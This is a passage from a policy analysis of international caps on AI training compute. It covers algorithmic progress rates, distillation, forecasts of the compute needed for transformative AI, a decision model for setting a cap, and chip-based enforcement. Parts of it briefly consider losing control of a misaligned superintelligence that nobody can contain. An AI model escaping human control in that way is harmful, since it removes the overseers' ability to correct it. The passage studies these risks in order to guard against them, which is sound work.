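C is the actual training compute, t is the number of years since a reference date, and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. If g is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now will match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP (10^24 × 3^3) with today's methods. That is slightly more compute than GPT-4 used. If g is 10, the same run will match one of 10^27 FLOP today. A developer could then stay within the strictest proposed cap and have as much effective compute as the loosest one now allows.

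The usual estimate of g, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure from the falling price of running models, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

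Most newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the central figure at 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, which includes post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked for the smallest training run that had reached each of several ability levels, then measured how quickly that minimum fell. The result was 16 or about 60, depending on how one averages the levels. MIRI's analyst settled on 20 for the following year after considering other evidence.

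| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor g (range) | In three years, a 10^24 run matches a run today of | Years until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected pre-training methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 9.3 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, models at the frontier | 6 (1–50) | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.9 |
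| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 (2–50) | 10^27 | 3.0 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 20 (2–200) | 8 × 10^27 | 2.3 |

The last two columns extend each rate into the future. The ranges are very wide, and the methods behind them have known faults. In the Epoch AI article, one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate writes that their model assumed every company had equally good methods, and that correcting this could change the result several-fold. MIRI's results for separate ability levels ranged from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic thought that spread suggested the method was unreliable, and added that newer models may do better partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks. The critic still agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low for catch-up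 progress.

Matching an existing ability is easier than reaching it first, because a developer can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Distillation is impossible when no stronger model exists. The right value of g therefore depends on the danger. Negotiators should use the faster catch-up rate to estimate how soon another developer could reproduce, with little compute, a model that already helps with known weapons. For superintelligence, they need the rate at which methods extend the frontier, which is probably slower and certainly harder to measure.

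The parties could try to keep effective compute constant by dividing the cap by g each year. After three years, a cap of 10^24 would fall to 3.7 × 10^22 if g is 3, and to 10^21 if g is 10. A single H100 can perform 10^21 operations in about a month. No inspectorate could police computation on that scale, so a low cap depends heavily on slowing the improvement in methods.

### Whether a cap would slow progress in methods

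Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods do not help small and large training runs equally, although the formula for effective compute assumes they do. They trained small language models with and without innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested increased training efficiency less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study had estimated 22,000-fold.

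Most of the difference seems to come from scale. Around 2017, the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, began to replace an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. In these experiments it was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the typical large runs of 2023, the researchers attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together.

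Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in methods. An idea that helps only in large training runs may look useless in small ones, so developers under a cap might never learn that it works. If so, MIRI's cap would slow AI progress more than its critics expect.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to about 10^22. Second, a cap of 10^24 is far above both figures, so developers under it would keep the full benefit of the transformer and lose only future innovations that need runs larger than the cap allows. Nobody knows how many of those there are.

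The other reason comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which accepts that past gains favoured large runs but offers a different explanation. If ability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, better algorithms always help, even if T is fixed. In an extreme alternative, ability equals min(A, T) × T, so once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help until compute grows, and a cap would stop progress. But companies may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected to keep scaling up. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well just below it.

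Epoch AI thinks better training data may explain most of the measured progress, since companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text. It is not clear that the gains from better data depend on scale. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the algorithms in monitored runs, but a developer could comply while training on much better data. To keep g low, the treaty would also need rules on data.

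Scale also makes it difficult to write effective compute into a treaty. Across a series of ever-larger modern models, efficiency would grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but would not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the models' advantage over it stays at a factor of two. The parties would have to agree on a reference method before they could agree on the level of the cap.

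### Reasoning training, distillation and longer inference

Some of the biggest recent gains in capability came after pre-training. One source is reasoning training, in which the model attempts many problems and reinforcement learning strengthens the approaches that succeed. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. On hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. o1 also spent longer on each answer, so the extra training does not account for all of the gain. Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

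A cap that counts all training would include this computation, but it would give every operation equal weight. Two models with the same total could differ greatly in capability, depending on how their developers divided the budget. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on pre-training would become less effective as companies turned to reasoning. He also cited reports that the largest pre-training runs had begun to produce disappointing results. Developers have nevertheless kept scaling up, so compute still helps inspectors identify the leading companies.

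Distillation is a bigger problem for a cap, because compute spent on a large model (the teacher) can benefit a small one (the student). Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Current rules typically count only the student's training. If a 10^26 FLOP model remained in use after an agreement, its answers could help someone train a much better 10^24 FLOP model than the cap's negotiators expected. A wider count could include the compute needed to produce those answers, but that would still be tiny compared with the compute used to train the teacher.

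People can also improve a system without any training. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways, including spending more computation on each answer, for example by generating many attempts and combining them. With such a technique, the small Chinese model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as a version of OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. A model with 4 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Qwen3-4B may therefore fall within even MIRI's limit.

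Tools can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Access to secret or specialised data can also help. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data had the same effect as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. That case is extreme, but the highest proposed cap is also a thousand times the lowest.

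These substitutes have limits. Fogelson and colleagues note that extra inference has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's long tasks, and Epoch AI points out that reasoning training depends on a strong pre-trained model. A small model with good tools will not equal a large model with the same tools. But the relevant comparison for a cap is between a model on the day it was trained and the same model a year later, after thousands of people have worked out how to get more from it. Negotiators should allow for these later gains if they judge a level safe based on what today's 10^24 models can do.

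### From a filter to a ban

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, that governments overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at each scale, and that a threshold may soon be obsolete. Much of the later evidence supports her, especially the 41-fold differences in efficiency within companies and the gains from reasoning training.

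Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a crude proxy, but think regulators should use it as an initial filter to choose which models to examine. The results of that examination should then determine what the developer has to do. Some mistakes are acceptable in an initial filter, and regulators can change the threshold if better methods make it obsolete. Other indicators, such as effective compute or tested abilities, would track risk better, but regulators cannot measure them as easily or as early.

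Their recommendation to count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They made it because later training usually added about 1% to the total, but when DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason in 2025, that stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI. The case for using compute as a filter still holds, and Epoch AI largely agrees. In its own critique, it lists the ways in which compute has become a worse guide to ability, but suggests that compute could still identify the models that deserve scrutiny.

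A flat prohibition is much harder to defend in this way. Heim and Koessler write that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take, and a ban on training is the most drastic such measure. They allow precautionary measures at a compute threshold if regulators can later remove any that prove unnecessary. When the threshold is a filter, regulators can find this out by testing the model, but a ban leaves no model to test, so the evidence for lifting it has to come from smaller models or from theory.

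To work as a filter, compute also only has to rank models roughly, and it does that fairly well at the frontier. A ban requires a limit that will remain, for years, below the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and none of the studies of compute and ability establishes one.

Hooker's objection does not rule out a cap. She shows that compute is a poor way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, but a cap meant to prevent superintelligence only has to keep the most capable model below a certain level, even if it also forbids many harmless models. If compute drives most progress at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues conclude, a cap would slow that progress even if nobody could say exactly when the danger would arise. Its supporters therefore have to argue that the danger is grave enough to justify forbidding harmless models, and that testing a model after training would be too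 late. They could meet part of Heim and Koessler's condition by making the cap provisional and having inspectors test the strongest models just below it.

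## Choosing a level without knowing where danger begins

Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a superintelligence, but negotiators still have to choose a cap. They could assign probabilities to the levels where the danger might begin, then weigh the chance of crossing into danger against the value of the AI a cap would forbid. Forecasters have already tried to estimate those probabilities, though to predict when AI would reach that level rather than to set a limit.

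### Forecasts of the compute required

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She started from the human brain. A transformative model, she guessed, would perform about 10^16 operations per second of its own experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Its training compute would then be:

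operations per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. The middle term is the hard one, because it depends on how long a model must act before it learns whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, but one that plans a research programme might wait years. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and that range alone covers seven or eight orders of magnitude. Her median estimates accordingly ran from about 10^31 FLOP to about 10^38. She combined them with three other comparisons and gave each a weight:

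| Hypothesis | What sets the compute requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
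| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% |

Cotra then gave levels below 10^23 FLOP almost no probability and reduced the probability of levels from there up to 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher levels. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used about 10^23 FLOP. She reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already.

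Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that Cotra's distribution spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude and that nobody could test it against intermediate milestones. They extrapolated the Chinchilla scaling law instead. The avoidable part of a model's loss determines how many tokens an ideal judge must read to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. If a model could write whole scientific papers that expert judges could not tell from real ones, it could presumably do the science. The compute needed to train such a model is an upper bound on the compute needed to train one that can do science, because there may be easier ways to do science than imitating scientists.

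Their distribution was also extremely wide, because they had to guess how many tokens the imitation must stay convincing for (roughly 3,000 to 140,000) and how much slower human judges are than ideal ones (roughly 10 to 290 times). Avoidable loss falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the 0.154th power of compute, so a tenfold change in either guess changes the estimate by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The first range therefore covers almost 11 orders of magnitude and the second between 9 and 10.

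Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* later squeezed this distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, partly because an upper bound overstates the requirement. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post about the same approach, gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP using 2022 methods, and a hard upper bound of about 10^40.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that ever-larger data centres would drive progress, but her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least. She assumed that methods improved by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. A cap based on a similar underestimate would be too high.

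Later forecasts use measurements of AI itself instead of brain comparisons. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimated the effective compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. One of its forecasters put the current speed-up at 2 times, thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and expected full automation of coding at 20 times. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three measures gave similar dates.

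These forecasts are better evidence about timing, but negotiators can't use them to decide how many FLOP to allow. The forecasts assume that methods keep improving, and software accounts for more than half of the progress in most of the 2025 model's simulations. The AI Futures Project now calls the idea that a single training-compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught". Anyone who wants probabilities for a fixed level of FLOP has to adapt the older, wider distributions.

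### An illustrative decision model

A simple model shows how such probabilities could lead to a cap. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody should read the results as a recommendation. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the cap, so that x = 24 means 10^24 FLOP. F(x) is the chance that the danger point lies below the cap, L is now the loss from crossing it, and b is the benefit of allowing one more order of magnitude. The best cap minimises:

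L × F(x) − b × x

At the minimum, L × f(x) = b, where f is the density of F, or roughly the chance per order of magnitude that the danger point lies at x. Negotiators should therefore raise the cap until a little more compute adds as much expected harm as benefit. The equation also has a solution above the middle of the distribution, but a cap set there is worse than one slightly higher or lower.

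Suppose x follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 2. That puts the danger point between 10^27 and 10^31 with a probability of about two-thirds. The mean is at least defensible. The middle of the 10^30 to 10^35 range is 10^32.5, and four years of better methods would lower it to 10^30.6 at a threefold yearly gain or 10^28.5 at a tenfold one. The best cap is then:

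x = 29 − 2 × √(2 × ln(0.1995 ÷ (b/L)))

The figure 0.1995 is the height of the bell curve at its peak. If b/L is 0.01, meaning that another tenfold increase in compute is worth 1% of the loss from crossing the danger point, the best cap is about 10^24.1. If b/L is 0.1, the best cap is about 10^26.65. Two governments could therefore agree on every forecast and still want caps that differ by a factor of about 350, because they weigh the benefits against the catastrophe differently.

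| Mean | Standard deviation | b/L | Best cap (FLOP) | Chance that the danger point lies below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2 | 0.01 | 10^24.1 | 0.7% |
| 29 | 2 | 0.1 | 10^26.65 | 12% |
| 28.05 | 2 | 0.01 | 10^23.15 | 0.7% |
| 28.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 10^25.7 | 12% |
| 29 | 1 | 0.01 | 10^26.3 | 0.3% |
| 29 | 1 | 0.1 | 10^27.3 | 5% |
| 29 | 3 | 0.01 | 10^22.2 | 1.1% |
| 29 | 3 | 0.1 | 10^26.7 | 23% |
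| 29 | 4 | 0.1 | No cap | – |

A change in the mean moves the cap by the same amount. The rows with a mean of 28.05 assume that methods improve threefold a year for two years, which lowers the danger point by a factor of nine, or 0.95 orders of magnitude. A two-year delay is realistic, since MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it proposed the numbers. If negotiators calculated a cap at the start of the talks and it came into force after two years, it would be nine times too high.

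Comparing a cap with no cap requires assuming some limit on how far training would grow. Suppose that limit is 10^30, which training runs would reach from 10^27 in a little over four years at the recent fivefold yearly growth. The chance of crossing the danger point would then be 69%. With b/L at 0.1, the extra compute beyond the best cap would be worth about a third of L but would add 57 percentage points of risk, so the cap is still better. Having no cap is better only if b/L exceeds about 0.19. The limit is needed because the formula counts benefits even after the danger point. Without a limit, those benefits would eventually outweigh certain catastrophe, which makes no sense if the catastrophe is extinction.

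### The driver in the fog

MIRI defends its low threshold by analogy with a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is. The right decision for that driver is "to slam on the brakes". MIRI likewise treats not knowing how many FLOP a superintelligence needs as a reason to be conservative.

In the illustration, greater uncertainty calls for a lower cap only when the loss is very large compared with the benefit. With b/L at 0.01, raising the standard deviation from 2 to 3 lowers the best cap by about two orders of magnitude. With b/L at 0.1, the same change hardly moves the cap, and at a standard deviation of 4 there is no longer a case for one. When the danger threshold could lie anywhere in a very wide range, the next increase in compute probably won't cross it, so a large enough benefit might justify the risk.

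Uncertainty about where danger begins justifies caution only because the possible harm is so severe. Scher and colleagues state this premise openly. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A government that accepts this comparison has good grounds for a low cap, but one that doubts extinction is a realistic outcome, or expects enormous benefits from each further advance in AI, needs a different argument for a low cap.

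The analogy also seems too weak to justify a cap of 10^24. Braking stops a car where it is, while this cap would require new models to use far less compute than existing ones. The difference arises because better methods lower the amount of compute at which danger begins. In the analogy, the cliff keeps moving towards the car after it has stopped, so the driver would want to reverse.

### The cost of waiting

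The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that stopping is also dangerous for people alive today. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine, which a safe superintelligence might provide. Considering only the interests of existing people, he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many cases he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which the abstract describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

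A cap low enough to prevent the capability would block that strategy. But Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) accepts that delay has real costs but thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would still restrain AI development considerably. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.

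Carlsmith approaches the dispute by comparing yearly risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year of waiting costs the average person a 0.75% chance of death. He assumes that civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

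Suppose the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is 20% today. If five years of safety research under a cap would lower it to 15%, the gain is one percentage point a year, which justifies the delay both for civilisation and for people alive today. If the research would lower it only to 19.5%, the gain is 0.1 points a year, which just offsets the losses from delay for civilisation but is far too small to offset them for people alive today. Carlsmith expects the required gains to be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom tolerates less delay, partly because he assumes a much higher yearly chance of death, 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is too high.

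This argument is more about how long a cap should last than about its level, but the two are connected because a lower cap forgoes more benefits each year and leaves safety researchers with weaker new models to study. MIRI reduces both drawbacks by letting people keep using models that predate the agreement and by inviting exemptions for safety evaluations. Carlsmith also criticises advocates who would keep restraint in place at a 1% risk, or until there is a formal proof of safety, without asking how quickly the risk is falling. A treaty could address that criticism by requiring the parties to review the benefits of further delay at fixed intervals.

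### Work that moves elsewhere

The decision model assumes that everyone obeys the cap. If a country stays outside the agreement or a group trains in secret, the world forgoes the benefits of larger training runs and may face the danger anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between the two countries, without global enforcement, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

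Evasion becomes more dangerous over time as methods improve. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but notes that automated research could speed it up. Overall, he guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophe for at least a few years.

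If there is an even chance that somebody outside the cap crosses the danger point anyway, the cap prevents only half as much expected loss, which has the same effect on the calculation as doubling b/L. If b/L was 0.01, the best cap rises from 10^24.1 to 10^24.7, a fairly small change, but if it was 0.1, a cap is no longer justified.

The effect is larger if a lower cap is easier to evade. That is plausible because, as MIRI acknowledges, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. Suppose evaders would train with 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors fail half the time under a cap of 10^24.1 but only a tenth of the time under a cap of 10^26. With the same bell curve, the chance that someone crosses the danger point is 8.3% under the low cap and 7.6% under the high one. These failure rates are invented and might well be wrong in either direction. Inspectors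 would look for large secret clusters under both caps, so a low cap would not necessarily make a run of 10^27 easier to hide. A proposal for a very low cap should still include an estimate of how well governments could enforce it.

### Losses that swamp the calculation

Critics can also object that once a calculation includes extinction, extinction determines the result. If L includes all future generations, b/L becomes tiny and the best cap keeps falling. In the illustration, a ratio of one in ten thousand gives a cap of 10^21.2, and a ratio of one in a million gives 10^19.1, which a single H100 at peak speed could reach in less than four hours. That last result depends on the danger point having about a 4 in 10 million chance of lying below the cap. Nobody can estimate such a probability, and this figure comes only from the choice to use a bell curve.

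Negotiators can rule out some of these absurd results by cutting off the bottom of the distribution, much as Cotra did, because developers have already trained many models above 10^23 FLOP without producing a superintelligence. The cap must also be high enough to enforce, because an unenforceable cap would prevent very little harm.

The more important reply is that delay may also threaten the whole future. If a nuclear war during the wait would destroy as much value as a misaligned superintelligence, the size of the loss cancels out, leaving only probabilities to compare, such as Carlsmith's 0.1 percentage points a year. This makes the problem manageable again, but it leaves out ordinary benefits such as better medicine, which count for almost nothing beside the survival of humanity. People who give those benefits substantial weight are in effect refusing to let the largest possible loss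 decide the matter, and calculation can't settle whether they are right.

### How large a safety margin to leave

Evidence from past training also suggests a way to set a cap without a full distribution. Suppose the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, proved that all training up to that level was safe with current methods. With the illustration's bell curve cut off below that point, the best cap is exactly that level, whether b/L is 0.01 or 0.1. A lower cap would give up benefits without improving safety, while a higher one would immediately add risk at a rate of nearly 12% per order of magnitude.

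Past runs don't fully prove that another run of the same size would be safe. MIRI says tests may miss what a model can do because evaluators fail to draw out an ability or don't consider how the model behaves when it works with others. Above all, a later run at that size will benefit from better methods.

The last of these can be calculated. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a cap meant to stay safe for t years should start t × log10(g) orders of magnitude below the highest level known to be safe. A cap of 10^24 is 2.7 orders of magnitude below the largest known run. That margin would last 5.7 years if methods improved threefold a year, or 2.7 years if they improved tenfold. It would last longer if limits on research were effective, and less long if some of it were set aside for abilities that testers have missed.

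This is a stronger argument for a low cap than the one based on the bell curve, because it rests on a rate that researchers can at least try to measure. It also means that the level depends on how long the agreement must hold without revision. A cap that the parties review and reset every year needs a much smaller margin than one they expect to leave unchanged for a decade.

### Starting low or starting high

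Negotiators could begin with a low cap and raise it as evidence comes in, or begin with a high one and lower it when warning signs appear. The main argument for starting low is that a cap set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. If a cap of 10^24 turns out to be too strict, the parties can raise it and developers can then train the models they had to forgo, whereas by the time a cap of 10^27 proves too loose, someone may already have trained a model that nobody can contain.

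Some losses from a low cap are permanent, however. People who die while waiting for a treatment will not benefit when it arrives, and a war that a safer technology might have prevented cannot be undone. But these losses build up year by year, which gives the parties time to notice them and raise the cap, whereas they might have no chance to correct the mistake if a high cap led to a misaligned superintelligence.

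Starting low would also make the danger point easier to study. MIRI argues that scaling laws cannot predict the field's progress while algorithms and data are improving quickly, but that some solid predictions might be possible if a halt stopped those improvements. A more precise estimate of the danger point can allow a much higher cap. In the illustration, with b/L at 0.01, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1 raises the best cap from 10^24.1 to 10^26.3, even though the expected danger point stays the same.

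Raising the cap and waiting to see whether anything goes wrong would be a poor way to gain that knowledge. With the original bell curve, a move from 10^24 to 10^25 has a 1.7% chance of crossing the danger point. If each step proves safe, the chance rises to 4.5% for the next step, 9.8% for the one after, and 17.8% for the move from 10^27 to 10^28. Each safe step rules out some low danger points, but the next step enters a range that was already more likely to contain the danger point. Before each step, the parties would need direct evidence that the next models were safe.

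Raising the cap may be politically difficult. Carlsmith points out that an international body could hardly judge whether a new model was safe without access to its developer's methods, and that the United States would assume anything it disclosed to Chinese staff would reach China's own AI projects. A cap that was meant to rise could therefore stay in place. He also worries about an overhang, in which progress builds up during a pause and then arrives faster than society can adapt. Raising the cap in small steps would reduce that danger, because developers would not gain access to several orders of magnitude more compute at once.

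Governments would give up less at first under a high starting cap, so more of them might sign. Inspectors could also practice on a few very large sites before having to find smaller ones. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route that builds up to their full agreement. But this approach depends on governments being able to tighten the cap later. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which world events and changes in AI development could make restraint harder. Scher and colleagues warn that while governments wait, chips may spread and AI may begin to speed up its own development. Companies that had invested in larger runs would also lobby against a lower limit.

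The voting rules could matter as much as the starting level. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. If both had to approve every change, either could block an increase or a reduction in the cap. A blocked reduction would be more dangerous, so the parties could schedule reductions in advance. The cap would then fall each year to keep pace with improving training methods, unless both countries agreed to stop it. Carlsmith similarly proposes that limits on compute become stricter over time.

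## How many developers and data centres each level would bind

Lowering the cap brings in more developers and smaller data centres. The cap constrains only developers that would otherwise train above it, but inspectors have to watch every data centre whose chips could carry out a training run that large, even if its owner uses them for inference or small experiments. A count of today's large models therefore understates the work of enforcement, especially at lower caps.

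### From operations to chips

A simple formula converts a cap into machines:

FLOP = chips × useful operations per second × seconds

Suppose an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second. That is its full peak speed at 16-bit precision, or about half its peak at the 8-bit precision that some developers now use. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs 8.64 × 10^21 operations, so finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time takes 116 chips, or about 15 standard eight-chip servers.

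| Cap (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Power they draw | Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Price to buy | H100s for a two-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 116 | 0.12 MW | $0.56 million | $3.6 million | 16 |
| 10^25 | 1,160 | 1.2 MW | $5.6 million | $36 million | 160 |
| 10^26 | 11,600 | 12 MW | $56 million | $360 million | 1,600 |
| 10^27 | 116,000 | 116 MW | $560 million | $3.6 billion | 16,000 |

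The power figures use the ratio in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, according to Epoch AI. The purchase prices are based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The $2 rent is an assumption. A developer that gets 40% of peak speed at 16-bit precision needs two and a half times as many chip-hours, so a 10^24 run would rent for $1.4 million. MIRI's figure of about $1 million lies between the two estimates. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) suggests a higher cost, putting 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Many companies and some universities could afford a 10^24 run even at several million dollars.

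A developer can do the same amount of training with fewer chips by running them for longer. This is why MIRI's draft allows no more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, a cluster that would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The last column of the table gives the cluster size that would reach each of the other caps in the same time.

Few companies would choose to train for that long. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, and a 10^24 run lasting nine months would need 43 chips. But that judgement comes from a period of rapid progress, when a model trained over a long run risks being out of date before it is finished. If a treaty slowed all developers' progress, a two-year run would be less wasteful, so inspectors could not assume that developers would avoid one.

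The 16-chip limit is less helpful for enforcing the draft's other thresholds. A cluster of that size would pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which developers need approval, in about a week. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft also prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about 72 days. Enforcing these rules on small clusters would depend largely on what their owners declare.

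Some proposals limit computing speed directly. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four name a cap on training compute: 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, 10^25 in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in two others. One of those two, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, also limits speed to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a run would reach only 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and would take more than three years to reach 10^27, so the proposal is much stricter than its cap suggests. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* allows ten times the speed, so a run could reach the same cap in 116 days.

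### Developers already above each level

The best public list of large models comes from Epoch AI, but it stops in mid-2025. It names 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, including the French start-up Mistral and the oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a third model above 10^26 FLOP.

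Counts are less complete at lower compute levels because smaller models often go unrecorded, so it is harder to estimate how many developers a lower cap would affect. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 known models above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 met its criteria for a notable model. The number above 10^24 FLOP was presumably between 33 and a few hundred.

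Researchers have tried to fill the gap with two forecasts. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) modelled how each year's new models would be spread across levels of training compute, then counted how many exceeded each threshold. They drew mainly on Epoch AI's database of notable models, using historical data from 2017 to 2023 to forecast 2024 to 2028.

Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing power and the length of training. It then distributed the other models below that run in the proportions seen since 2010. Its central scenario assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year. Epoch AI also found that, in two of its three scenarios, the world could not supply enough power for all these runs in 2030, so it lowered its assumptions about investment.

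| Level (FLOP) | Kumar and Manning, median for end of 2026 | Kumar and Manning, range for end of 2028 | Epoch AI, start of 2027 | Known models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 | 103–306 | – | 33 by mid-2025 |
| 10^26 | 24 | 45–148 | About 30 (10–80) | 3 |
| 10^27 | 2 | – | – | None confirmed |

The forecasts for 2026 are far above the number of known models, but that number is a poor check on them. Nobody has published a reliable count for 2026, and the leading companies rarely disclose their training compute. To match the forecast at 10^25, developers would have had to add 44 models in the 18 months after Epoch AI's list ended, about twice the earlier pace. That is plausible, given how quickly the cost of such a run has fallen.

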